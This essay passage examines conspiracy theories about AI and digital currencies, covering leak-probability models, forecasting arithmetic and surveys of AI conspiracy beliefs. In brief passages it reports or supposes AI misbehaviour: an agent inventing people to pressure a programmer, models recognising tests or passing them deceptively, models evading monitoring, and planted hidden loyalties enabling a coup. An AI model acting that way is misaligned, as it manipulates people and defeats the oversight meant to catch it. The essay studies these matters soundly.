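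Keeley's main example is the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people. The bomber, Timothy McVeigh, drove away in a car without licence plates, and a policeman stopped him. This is odd behaviour for the leader of a plot, and some writers took it as a sign that McVeigh was a scapegoat. But people who plan terrible crimes also make stupid mistakes, and Keeley replies that even the best theory should not fit every reported fact, because some reported facts are false.

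Keeley thinks the common complaint that nothing could ever refute a conspiracy theory is too quick. Missing evidence is less surprising if somebody has the motive and the means to hide it. Richard Nixon tried to mislead investigators, for example, whereas nobody is hiding the neutrinos that physicists find hard to detect.

Keeley argues that believing a conspiracy theory requires distrusting more and more people over time. One theory about the Oklahoma City bombing begins with a few federal agents who knew of the plot and failed to stop it. When the FBI investigates and does not report this, a believer has to add the FBI to the cover-up, and then the journalists who must have found out. Each investigation that finds nothing adds more people to the plot, until the believer distrusts almost everyone who could supply evidence, including evidence for the theory.

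Anyone who believes in the plan Hohmann describes has to explain why Congress banned the digital dollar, why a British prime minister dropped digital ID, and why Canadian judges ruled against the freezing of protesters' accounts. If they were all pretending to oppose the plan, then most of the people who could have stopped it are part of it.

Growing distrust is a drawback of a conspiracy theory, but it does not refute the theory. Keeley's 1999 article opens with several conspiracy theories, including one that the US National Security Agency (NSA) monitors and records all transatlantic communications. Edward Snowden's documents later showed that the agency and its partners were tapping fibre-optic cables on a huge scale. "All" was an exaggeration, but people who distrusted official denials at the time were closer to the truth than people who accepted them.

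Other philosophers define conspiracy theories partly by the features that make them suspect. *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* (Cassam, 2023) contrasts these critical definitions with neutral ones. On one critical account, conspiracy theories are speculative, contrary to received opinion, extravagantly complicated, mostly the work of amateurs, and *self-sealing* (immune to counter-evidence). The official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001 described a secret plot by al-Qaeda, but it is not a conspiracy theory on this account.

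Two of these features, being an amateur and contradicting official accounts, are poor guides. The bank depositors whose health codes turned red in Zhengzhou were amateurs contradicting an official system, and they were right. Self-sealing is a better sign because it depends on how people handle evidence, not on who they are.

In *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, Dentith defends *particularism*, the view that each conspiracy theory should be judged on its own merits. *Generalism* is the view that people can assess conspiracy theories as a class. In *Genuine Generalism*, Thorpe and Kallestrup argue that the current dispute is only verbal, because each side is right about what it means by "conspiracy theory", but they then revive a more substantive version of it.

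Harris (2022) defends a milder generalism, an initial scepticism towards theories that contradict the authorities best placed to know. Dentith (2026) replied in a conference talk that scepticism this mild cannot justify dismissing any theory.

If the definition of a conspiracy theory is neutral enough to include Watergate, Dentith's side has to be right that the label alone doesn't show whether a theory is true. But nobody has time to investigate every theory, and a reader can reasonably start by assuming that a plot is unlikely if it needs thousands of people to keep quiet, with the exact probability depending on how well people keep secrets.

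### How long could 10,000 people keep a secret?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a formula for the chance that a conspiracy comes to light. If the number of conspirators stays constant, it is

L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here L is the probability that someone inside exposes the plot within t years, N is the number of people who know about it, and p is each person's chance of revealing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident.

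1. One person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − p, so all N people do so with probability (1 − p)^N.
2. The chance of at least one leak in a year is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.
3. Grimes treats this as a steady yearly rate of exposure, and the exponential converts it into a probability over t years.

To estimate p, Grimes took three real scandals and assumed that each had reached at least a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out. For the NSA surveillance that Snowden revealed, he counted 30,000 people over six years, which gives p = 4.09 in a million. He got almost the same estimate for the US Public Health Service's study in Tuskegee, Alabama, which left Black men without treatment for syphilis. For bad forensic science at the FBI, he counted 500 people over six years, which gives 245 in a million. He used the lowest of the three figures to favor the conspirators.

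If each of 10,000 people has a 4.09 in a million chance of leaking the secret in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 4 percent. Over 20 years, the chance of exposure is 1 − e^(−0.80), or about 55 percent. It is 54 percent if the individual leak rate is exactly 4 in a million. The result depends heavily on which scandal is used to estimate that rate.

| People who know | Exposed within 20 years, at the NSA rate | At the FBI rate |
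|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Five weeks after the original paper appeared, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula for plots in which the number of people involved changes over time, but kept the one for plots in which it stays constant. Grimes used the corrected model again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

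Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that all three scandals were exposed, and nobody can count the secrets that never were. Grimes admits that this could make his leak rate too high, but thinks his other assumptions more than compensate. Hagen also objects that the Tuskegee researchers published their work openly in medical journals. They deceived mainly the patients, so the case is weak evidence of how long thousands of insiders can keep quiet.

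Hagen also objects to the head counts. Grimes assumed that all 411,000 people employed at NASA's peak would have known if the moon landings were faked. Hagen suggests a few hundred. With 300 people and the NSA leak rate, the chance of exposure over 50 years falls to 6 percent.

But the leak rate was also based on whole-staff counts. If only 1,000 of the NSA's 30,000 staff had known about the programme, the rate per person would be about 30 times higher, and the same 300 hoaxers would face an 84 percent chance of exposure. The model is useful for judging a particular plot only if someone knows roughly how many people had the secret, and with real conspiracies that is usually one of the last things to come out.

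A leak may not settle the matter either, because confessions can be false. Lloyd Jowers, a Memphis restaurant owner, said he had played a part in the murder of Martin Luther King, and he implicated government agencies. A civil jury agreed in 1999, but the Justice Department investigated and did not find him credible. Some plots also need secrecy only briefly, so the conspirators may have what they wanted before anybody talks.

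The formula has an even more basic limit here, because it applies only to secrets and these policies are public. Millions of people can know about India's programmable money or Shenzhen's expiring money, and the policies go ahead anyway. The only part of the combined story that is supposed to be secret is the shared purpose behind the policies. If 10,000 officials and bankers had shared that secret for 40 years, even the generous leak rate would give an 80 percent chance that one of them would have exposed it by now.

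The formula doesn't apply to misaligned AI, which does not depend on people keeping a secret, but it does apply to AI-enabled coups. If ten people at an AI company planned to give a model hidden loyalties, the chance that one of them would leak the plan within two years would be below 1 percent, even at the FBI rate. In such a case, outside checks on the model matter more than the hope that someone will talk.

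### Five steps at even odds

A long story is also true only if all of its steps happen. When each of the five steps in the October story had a 70 percent chance, the chance of all five was about 17 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the chance of all five is about 3 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to the misalignment argument for AI risk, which also has five steps. Even odds at each step again give a 3 percent chance that all five hold. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his six premises in the same way.

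Researchers who expect a higher risk can reply that the steps are connected. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of the five steps has a 90 percent chance of happening if it is hard and a 10 percent chance if it is easy. Each step considered alone then has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying those five estimates gives about 3 percent. But the chance of all five happening is about 30 percent (half of 0.9 to the fifth power plus half of 0.1 to the fifth power). The multiplication is wrong because it treats the fifth step as a 50 percent chance even after the first four have happened, when AI is almost certainly hard to control.

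Several routes can also lead to the same outcome. If five independent routes each have a 3 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 14 percent. An author can lower an estimate by dividing one step into three, or raise it by merging steps, so the number of premises is partly a matter of presentation.

People who tell the combined story can make the same replies. A hidden plan would connect the steps, since planners who staged the attack would have the new money ready. If a CBDC failed, they could use stablecoins instead. The replies are mathematically valid in both cases, but each has a drawback.

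When the steps in an account are connected, its conclusion depends on what connects them. The misalignment argument depends on how capable AI systems are and how reliably people can control them, which researchers can study long before any disaster. The combined story depends on the existence of the planners, and the evidence for them is the weakest part of the story. Having many routes makes an account more probable but less informative, because if almost any development could be part of the danger, people learn little from a particular development about whether the danger is real.

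### Where the accounts differ

The clearest comparison is between the strongest version of the combined story, Hohmann's, and the argument from misalignment.

| | Hohmann's story | Misalignment argument |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Planners want control and conceal it | Developers want a useful system, and the harm is a side effect |
| Public evidence | Genuine policies and quotations, but no document or witness for the plan | Published experiments and incident reports, but no case of a takeover |
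| Predictions | A staged attack, then new money, with the Great Reset due by 2030 | More deception and resistance to control as systems improve, with very different dates |
| Counter-evidence | A setback means that the plan is late | Good behaviour counts for less if the model recognised a test |
| Remedy | Expose the planners and prepare for the crisis | Test and monitor systems, and limit what they can do |

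Intent helps separate these two accounts, but it would be a bad general test. The plotters in Davidson and colleagues' argument about coups also want power and hide their aims. That argument differs from Hohmann's story mainly in being a warning rather than an accusation.

The evidence for misalignment also has gaps. AI companies choose which incidents to disclose, and outsiders cannot repeat experiments on unreleased models. But skeptics can examine the published tests and argue about what they show, and the UK AI Security Institute replayed its own incident to test one explanation of it.

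The misalignment argument is weakest in how it treats counter-evidence. If bad behaviour shows that a model is dangerous and good behaviour shows that it is hiding something, no result could reassure anyone. Keeley's comparison with neutrinos applies here because an AI system, unlike a neutrino, may try to avoid detection. Researchers have independent reasons to suspect this, since models sometimes state that they are in a test, but there is a limit to how far researchers can discount good results.

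Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a harmful hidden goal. A model with such a goal would behave well enough to pass the test 80 percent of the time, and a model without one would pass 99 percent of the time. If the model passes, the tester's estimate should fall from 20 to about 17 percent. If it fails, the estimate should rise to about 83 percent. A pass is still evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence because a deceptive model would probably pass too.

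The rules of probability require the tester's estimates after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how likely each result is, to average to the original 20 percent, so the two results cannot both raise the estimate. Anyone who would become more worried after either result has made an error, whether the subject is a language model or a central bank.

Some remedies need less evidence than others. Limits on freezing bank accounts would protect people even if nobody is planning a takeover, and narrow permissions for AI agents would prevent ordinary accidents. Other proposals would do much more harm if the theory behind them is wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that advanced AI would kill everyone, want an international ban on developing it, enforced even at the risk of nuclear retaliation. Supporting that ban requires far more confidence in the theory than deciding to test models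 more carefully.

### From CBDCs to stablecoins

After the United States barred a CBDC, some people who had predicted one, including Bryan Smith of Endtime Ministries, warned about stablecoins and tokens instead. Hohmann uses several of these ideas at once. His October article begins with a "crypto-based digital currency", moves on to the tokenization of all assets, on which he recommends a new book by Patrick Wood, and then quotes Dowd on CBDCs.

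Part of this shift is reasonable. The GENIUS Act requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze coins, so someone who mainly worried that the authorities could block payments had good reason to look at stablecoins next. The narrower claim that the authorities could block stablecoin payments rests on a public law, and it would be much weaker if Congress removed the power to freeze coins.

Moving the whole plan from one currency to another is harder to justify. Dowd expects AI to monitor payments, and says "the only way you can do that is with the CBDC". If he is right, the American ban is a serious setback for the planners and should make people less confident that they exist, or at least that they are powerful. If stablecoins would work just as well, Dowd's statement is wrong. A storyteller therefore cannot keep both the statement and the same confidence in the plan.

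Hohmann also reports another of Dowd's explanations, that the plan is behind schedule. This could be true, since real plans do run late, but someone who can always claim another delay never has to count a missed date as evidence against the theory.

The arithmetic from the AI test applies here too. Suppose someone gives the plan a 40 percent chance of being real, and thinks a ban has a 20 percent chance of passing if the plan is real and a 50 percent chance if it is not. After the ban passes, the estimate should fall to about 21 percent. A believer might object that clever planners would allow a ban as a distraction, making a ban equally likely whether or not the plan is real. The estimate then stays at 40 percent, but the believer can no longer treat repeal of the ban as evidence for the plan, because repeal would be just as uninformative.

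A related test comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos and applies to changes in a theory. A revision is progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if it only explains away the last failure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* includes belonging to a progressive research programme among its criteria for believing a conspiracy theory. By this test, a writer who warned in advance that issuers would freeze stablecoins deserves more credit than one who started warning about stablecoins only after the ban.

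AI forecasts should face the same test. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many enthusiasts in August 2025, some of them pushed back their predicted dates for human-level AI. A later date is the correct response to slower progress than expected, but it could also be an excuse. The revision was honest if the same people would have moved their dates earlier after a surprisingly good model, and if they said what they expected to see before the new date.

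Carlsmith's upward revision in 2022 only partly meets this standard. He publicly replaced his old number but gave no new figures for the premises, so readers could not check his reasons. Christiano's warning of a high risk within three years has a similar weakness. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2029, he could correctly say that a high risk is not a certainty. A forecast of what models will do before then, such as how often they will evade monitoring in standard tests, could be checked sooner.

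### Is belief in AGI a conspiracy theory?

Some critics direct the accusation at the AI industry. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means a machine that can match people on a wide range of mental tasks. Heaven (2025) argued in the MIT Technology Review article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* that the idea of AGI is "a lot like a conspiracy theory".

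One parallel between conspiracy theories and the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is vagueness. The term became popular after 2007, when Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. Legg said he did not have an especially clear definition and did not think he needed one. Another parallel is that the predicted date keeps moving. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking among technologists, earlier studied a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, the others decided that each death was in effect a suicide. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven sees a milder version of this habit in the response to GPT-5.

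He also points to believers' feeling that they have seen a truth others miss, and to their hopes of salvation or fears of apocalypse. Money is involved too. An executive at an AI company told the magazine that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because otherwise it would be hard to recruit from the trading firm Jane Street.

Heaven concedes that the analogy is imperfect and says he does not mean to dismiss the field's real achievements. He admits that one standard element of a conspiracy theory is missing, since believers in AGI do not accuse a hidden group of holding it back. He suggests that the technology leaders might be the puppet masters, because they profit most from the idea.

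Belief in AGI is a forecast about technology, and the companies pursuing AGI say so publicly, so it is not a conspiracy theory if that means explaining events by a secret, harmful plan. The features Heaven describes, such as the hope of salvation, fit millennialism better. His suggestion about puppet masters is closer to a conspiracy theory than the forecast is, although making extravagant public promises to attract investors is mostly marketing.

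In 2025 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because its supporters use a vague future benefit to justify present harms. For instance, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has argued that people will not solve climate change by themselves and that it is better to build the data centres and let AI solve it. AI Now adds that warnings about extinction also help AI companies by making flawed products seem immensely powerful.

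*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) similarly notes that definitions of AGI tend to suit whoever is using them. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in profit.

These are good reasons to distrust the word in a sales pitch or a budget request, but they do not show that the technology is impossible or safe, because a company can exaggerate a real danger. The argument for AI risk can also be made without the term. Carlsmith's version specifies particular kinds of work, and an observer can check AI's ability at each one separately.

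David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who expects AGI in about five years, rejected the comparison with faith when Heaven raised it. Krueger thinks insisting that AGI will not arrive takes more faith, though he accepts that nobody knows for certain. His reply is fair against anyone who calls AGI impossible, but the lack of an obvious obstacle does not show that AGI will arrive within five years.

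Heaven described a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything as "a dream, unmoored from reality", a claim that progress since then has made look dated. A year later, in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-found refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about hard logic problems that computer scientists had relied on for more than two decades. Models have also improved on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar environments that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best models scored below 1 percent in March 2026, and by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent on the standard version.

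These results also weaken an argument that the AI Now Institute based on a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in early 2025. In that survey, 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. They may still be right about the methods, but their answers are a poor guide to what AI can do at the end of 2026.

No machine can yet "do it all". The gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe between tasks a computer can check and open-ended ones still matters, because a proof is easy to check and a government policy is not. Greater ability also supports only part of the case for AI risk. It makes Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build such agents, much more likely. But an AI system can solve a famous problem and still do what its operators ask, so the later premises about unintended goals and lasting loss of power need their own evidence.

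## Who believes these stories, and do surveys measure that well?

Psychologists have only recently begun to measure belief in conspiracy theories about AI. On average, participants in American and Chinese studies leaned towards disbelief, while those in a Turkish study leaned towards belief. This is weak evidence that the three countries differ, because the researchers used different questions, and some of the statements they counted as conspiracy beliefs are partly true.

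### Do people keep the two plots apart?

Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, ran four studies with 1,897 people. They sort conspiracy theories about AI into domination by people who use AI and domination by AI itself, the same two plots found in the popular stories.

In the first study, 300 Americans, paid through the research website Prolific, rated ten statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The conspirators were people in five statements and AI in the other five. One of the statements about people was that governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly, infringing their privacy. One of the statements about AI was "AI intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity".

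Answers to the two sets correlated at 0.78, where 1 would mean that one set of answers perfectly predicted the other. Zhao and colleagues concluded that both sets measure much the same thing and combined them into one score. The difference between the plots matters a great deal for choosing a remedy, but it seems to matter much less for whether people believe them.

Something other than a single underlying belief could explain the answers. Someone who dislikes AI may agree with almost anything bad about it, and some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. The statistical support for treating the ten statements as measures of one belief is also mixed. Two of three standard checks were satisfactory, but the third gave an error of 0.135, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be below 0.08.

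The average score was 3.17, below the midpoint of 4. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 27 percent of participants would have been above the midpoint. Some of them could have scored that high by agreeing strongly with the statements about governments and companies while mildly rejecting the ones about AI.

Zhao and colleagues also found that belief was higher among people who thought AI could operate without human help (a correlation of 0.32) and lower among people who thought AI and humans had the same interests (−0.19). Belief was not significantly related to how intelligent people thought AI was or how easy they found its decisions to understand.

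### A shopping app that needs no instructions

A survey like this can't show whether seeing AI as independent makes people suspicious or the other way round, so Zhao and colleagues followed it with experiments. They asked 400 Americans to read about ShopWise, an imaginary AI that recommends products in a shopping app. Half read that ShopWise needs instructions from its users, and half read that it doesn't. Within each half, some read that it serves the users' interests and others read that it serves the developers' interests.

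The participants then described what using the app would be like and rated five statements. One was that governments or corporations use ShopWise to collect personal information in order to control society.

The next experiment used another 400 Americans and an imaginary banking chatbot called ChatBanker. The last one repeated the ShopWise experiment with 400 Americans and 397 people in China. The table gives the average belief in each condition on a scale from 1 to 7.

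| Experiment | AI needs users' input | AI does not need it | AI serves users | AI serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopWise, United States | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| ChatBanker, United States | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| ShopWise, United States and China | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Both descriptions made a significant difference each time. The largest difference, 2.83 versus 3.74, is a moderate effect for such research. But every average stayed below 4, so the more worrying descriptions mostly made people less sure that nothing was wrong.

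Participants were randomly assigned to the descriptions, so the descriptions very probably caused the differences. It is less clear that the participants made a mistake. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they represented autonomy through privacy. An app that tailors its advice without asking the user for anything must get its information somewhere else, so a participant could reasonably infer that a company is collecting personal data. The statement's phrase "in order to control society" goes well beyond that inference, but participants had to accept or reject the statement as a whole.

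The same is true of the other description. People who learn that a bank's chatbot serves the bank have a reason to trust it less. An AI that acts without people and has different interests from theirs is also roughly what Carlsmith's argument about misalignment requires. The experiments therefore can't distinguish a shift toward conspiracy thinking from reasonable worry.

Americans scored higher than Chinese participants in the last experiment. Zhao and colleagues had expected autonomy to matter more to Americans, who tend to be more concerned about privacy, but found no significant difference. Whose interests the AI served mattered far more in China, where it accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in belief, compared with about 1 percent in the United States.

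Lower concern about privacy explained part of the gap between the countries. The samples also differed in age and education. The Chinese participants were almost seven years younger on average, and 92 percent of them had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 57 percent of the Americans. People in China may also hesitate to agree in an online survey that a government is using an app to control society.

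### How much does fear explain?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that an independent or self-interested AI seems threatening, and that people who feel threatened look for someone to blame. They tested this by asking participants whether AI made them worry that something bad would happen to society, and the results were mixed.

| Study | Did the sense of threat help explain the effect of autonomy? | Did it help explain the effect of shared interests? |
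|---|---|---|
| First survey | Yes | Yes |
| ShopWise, United States | Yes | No |
| ChatBanker | No | Yes |
| ShopWise, United States and China | Yes | Yes |

In the pooled data, threat helped to explain both effects. The pooled figures have the opposite signs from the individual studies, probably because the results for autonomy and shared interests were swapped. If so, the size of each effect would change, but both would still be significant. In the first survey, fear for society, not people's fear for themselves, helped to explain the connection.

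Other experiments support the first half of the explanation. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, described an AI to 2,702 people as autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Describing it as autonomous made AI seem more threatening, and had a larger effect than describing it as sentient. These experiments measured fear of AI, but not belief in a plot.

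*Why existential threats increase conspiracy beliefs* (Mao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes two mental habits that could lead from fear to suspicion. One is *hypersensitive agency detection* (seeing intention where there may be none), as when someone takes a creaking floorboard for a burglar. The other is *illusory pattern perception* (seeing order in unrelated events), as when a gambler thinks a run of heads makes tails more likely. In five Chinese studies with 1,171 people in total, these habits helped explain the link between threats and belief in plots by outsiders.

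A reader with both habits might connect a failed banking app, a digital currency trial and a new traffic camera, and then look for the person behind them. But the threats in these studies were monkeypox, genetically modified food and Japan's release of water from a damaged nuclear plant. AI may be different, because some AI systems do pursue goals. In the UK AI Security Institute's laboratory, an agent invented people to put pressure on a programmer, so anyone who saw a purpose behind the messages was right.

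Evidence from following people over time gives less support to the idea that fear explains conspiracy beliefs. Fox (2025), in *Do stress, depression and anxiety lead to beliefs in conspiracy theories over time?*, surveyed 970 people in Australia, New Zealand and Britain seven times, a month apart. Fox tested 15 predictions about whether distress leads to conspiracy beliefs or the reverse. Only one held up, which was a small effect of anxiety on later belief.

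Both sets of results can be right. General anxiety differs from believing that a particular technology endangers society, and fear may change what people believe about the thing they fear without making them more suspicious of everything else. VU Amsterdam's press release about Zhao's doctoral research, *A sense of threat fuels belief in conspiracy theories* (2026), links the rapid rise of AI to "a greater susceptibility to conspiracy theories", but the ShopWise and ChatBanker experiments changed only what people believed about ShopWise and ChatBanker.

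Influence may also run the other way. Zhao's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories and Societal Challenges*, describes four further experiments with a total of 2,201 participants, some of whom read conspiracy theories about AI. The first found no significant effect, but in the later ones people who had read the theories saw AI as more humanlike. People who see AI this way may find it easier to imagine it plotting, although the thesis abstract does not report testing this.

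### A scale from Turkey

In *Dark Future*, Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025) built a standard questionnaire, the AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale, in four steps.

1. They wrote 49 statements after looking at conspiracy theories on social networks and at research on people's concerns about AI.
2. Language and measurement experts reviewed the statements, and the researchers removed five.
3. In May and June 2024, 788 volunteers in Turkey rated the rest from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Using the answers of 423 of them, the researchers grouped statements that people tended to answer alike, and dropped those that fitted no group or more than one.
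4. They checked the resulting groups against the answers of the other 365 volunteers.

Thirty statements remained, in five groups. The averages below combine the scores that Lin and colleagues report separately for men and women. The last two columns show how each group of statements correlates with a questionnaire about losing jobs to AI and with a five-item questionnaire on conspiracy theories in general.

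| Part of the scale | Statements | Average, 1 to 5 | Anxiety about jobs | General conspiracy belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global control | 8 | 3.4 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Disinformation | 5 | 3.7 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Human labour and intelligence | 7 | 3.9 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Arms rivalry and world peace | 5 | 4.0 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Relationships and social influence | 5 | 4.0 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Whole scale | 30 | 3.7 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

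The volunteers were 25 years old on average, and more than half were university students. They found the survey through internet forums, Facebook and WhatsApp, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. The averages therefore can't be taken as estimates for Turkey as a whole.

Even so, the pattern is odd for a measure of conspiracy belief. The volunteers agreed least with the part on global control, which is closest to the combined story, and most with the parts on weapons and human relationships. Every part was also more closely connected with anxiety about jobs than with belief in other conspiracy theories. That is partly because two of the questionnaires are about AI, while the general one covers things like hidden evidence of aliens. But a translator who expects to lose work to AI is not alleging a plot, and such worries may account for much of the score.

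Education also had an unexpected effect. Graduates averaged 3.75 on the whole scale and people with only secondary schooling 3.51, although less education usually goes with more belief in false information. Perhaps graduates read more about AI and recognise statements that are partly true. Consistent with that explanation, education made no significant difference to scores on global control. But it also made no significant difference on a five-item short version of the scale, and Lin and colleagues did not test what the volunteers knew. Women scored slightly higher than men, at 3.73 against 3.56.

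### What a high score can mean

Lin and colleagues write that conspiracy theories usually rest on the belief that someone is carrying out a secret and harmful plan. One of their original 49 statements was "AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans". This is a forecast that mentions no secret or plan, and some AI researchers would agree with it. Many other people fear something similar. According to a survey that Pauketat and colleagues cite, 48 percent of American adults in 2023 agreed that AI is a likely cause of human extinction.

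Another statement, which the experts reworded, predicted that AI will run the world while "a handful of humans" hold the real power. Davidson and colleagues' warning about AI-enabled coups is similar, and people can share their worry without thinking that a plot exists today.

The general questionnaires include clearer examples. *Evaluating the psychometric properties of the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale* quotes the statement that a "small, secret group of people" makes all major world decisions. Anyone who agrees with this statement believes in hidden planners.

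The statement about governments and corporations in Zhao and colleagues' survey has a different problem. It is partly documented, as the sale of drivers' locations and the police platform in Xinjiang show. "Constantly" is an exaggeration for most people, but respondents have to rate the statement as a whole, and a well-informed privacy lawyer might well choose 6 out of 7.

Questions about *conspiracy mentality*, a general tendency to explain events by secret plots, can have the same fault. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, gave 298 American online workers a five-item questionnaire measuring it. One item is that many important things happen "which the public is never informed about". That is plainly true. For example, even the Australian government did not hear of the Medicare breach for months. Other psychologists have criticised this questionnaire for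 mixing rational beliefs with conspiracy theories.

Stein and colleagues found that people with a stronger conspiracy mentality had a somewhat lower opinion of AI, with a correlation of −0.22. But conspiracy mentality predicted opinions only weakly. Together with age, gender and eight other personality traits, it explained only 14 percent of the variation in opinion, of which it added 4 percentage points. The average opinion of AI was mildly favourable, at 3.60 out of 5.

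An average score can also hide the most important difference between respondents. Suppose a questionnaire asks people to rate three statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree): one about documented surveillance, one predicting that AI will escape control, and one alleging a secret plan by bankers. An AI safety researcher might answer 7, 6 and 1, while a reader who trusts Hohmann might answer 4, 4 and 6. Both average 4.67, though only the second believes the claim about bankers.

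This matters mainly because people other than psychologists might use the scores. Lin and colleagues suggest that government staff could use their scale to identify people's conspiracy tendencies and design programmes to stop the theories from spreading. Officials who did this might treat a fear of unemployment as a delusion, and if they kept records of who worries about surveillance, they would give those people more reason to worry.

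### Separating fact, forecast and plot

A better questionnaire would ask about these things separately and use a different kind of answer for each.

| What to measure | Example | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of facts | A carmaker has sold data about where its customers drove | True, false or don't know |
| Forecasts | AI systems will escape human control by 2040, and people will be unable to regain it | A probability from 0 to 100 percent |
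| Belief in a secret plot | Officials and bankers are secretly planning to use AI to control what people buy | Agreement from 1 to 7, or don't know |
| Values | No government should be able to block a lawful purchase | Agreement from 1 to 7 |

Surveys should ask people how likely the forecast is, because simple agreement or disagreement is hard to interpret. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI may be very worried, yet would have to disagree with a statement that it will happen.

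The factual part should also include false statements, such as that China gives every citizen a single national score, so that people cannot do well simply by agreeing with everything. Stein and colleagues took a similar precaution in their scale of attitudes to AI, in which half the statements are favourable and half unfavourable. Whether a statement was favourable or unfavourable accounted for about a fifth of the variation the answers shared, so wording can have a large effect.

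For one of two measures of belief, Fox instead asked only about particular theories that the evidence clearly contradicts. This avoids counting informed people as believers. The method works well for claims about the past, but nobody can yet tell whether a forecast for 2040 is right.

Researchers could use the separate scores to settle some of the open questions. If Turkish graduates scored higher because they knew more, they should do better on the facts without believing more in the plot. If the 0.78 correlation reflects a single belief, then among people who know the same amount and dislike AI equally, those who suspect human plotters should still be more likely to suspect AI.

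The categories would need regular revision. Before 2013, a researcher would probably have listed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records under secret plots. Snowden's leaks showed that it was a fact, so the researcher would have had to move it, and respondents who had believed it was happening would have been right.

### Who will end the world?

Research on religious and secular ideas about the end of the world has already benefited from asking separate questions. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive ...*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies and then gave it to 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

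They measured five things: how soon people think the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence people think they have over it, and whether it will be good or bad. A person can believe in both human and supernatural causes. Endtime Ministries, for example, expects people to build the technology and the Antichrist to use it.

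According to Felton's *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End In Their Lifetime* (2026), 28.9 percent of participants expected the world to end in their lifetime. Because the researchers chose the sample for its religious variety, the national figure may differ. Participants also had different events in mind. Matthew Billet, the lead researcher, explains in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a change that could lead to a utopia.

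Each participant then considered one of five kinds of global risk, such as environmental or technological risk, and said how much they would support three extreme actions against it: spending 10 percent of American national income on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

| Belief about the end of the world | How people responded to the risk |
|---|---|
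| It is near | They saw the risk as more serious and gave more support to extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | They saw the risk as more serious and gave more support to extreme action |
| A divine force will cause it | They gave less support to extreme action |
| It will be good | They tolerated more risk but also gave more support to extreme action |

The last result puzzled the researchers, because one might expect people who welcome the end to leave it alone. Some of these people may have liked the idea of overthrowing the social order for its own sake, since a new order is part of what they hope for.

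Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards* that the patterns remained when Billet and colleagues controlled for general conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. Beliefs about the end of the world are therefore more than a by-product of conspiratorial thinking. The study only compared people who already held these beliefs, so it does not show that the beliefs cause people to support or oppose action.

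The findings suggest that people who are equally frightened of AI may want very different things from politicians. Someone who thinks engineers are about to cause a disaster has a reason to demand that they stop, while someone who thinks AI fulfils a prophecy may see little point in regulation, or may even see an international agreement on AI as another sign of the coming world government. But only about a fifth of participants (roughly 280 people) considered technological risks, and that category covered disinformation as well as AI.

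The choice of actions also makes the study hard to apply to the combined story. Many people who tell that story fear martial law as part of the plot. They might strongly oppose martial law and strongly favour overthrowing the government, in which case a single score for "extreme action" would make them look moderate.

### The missing question about digital money

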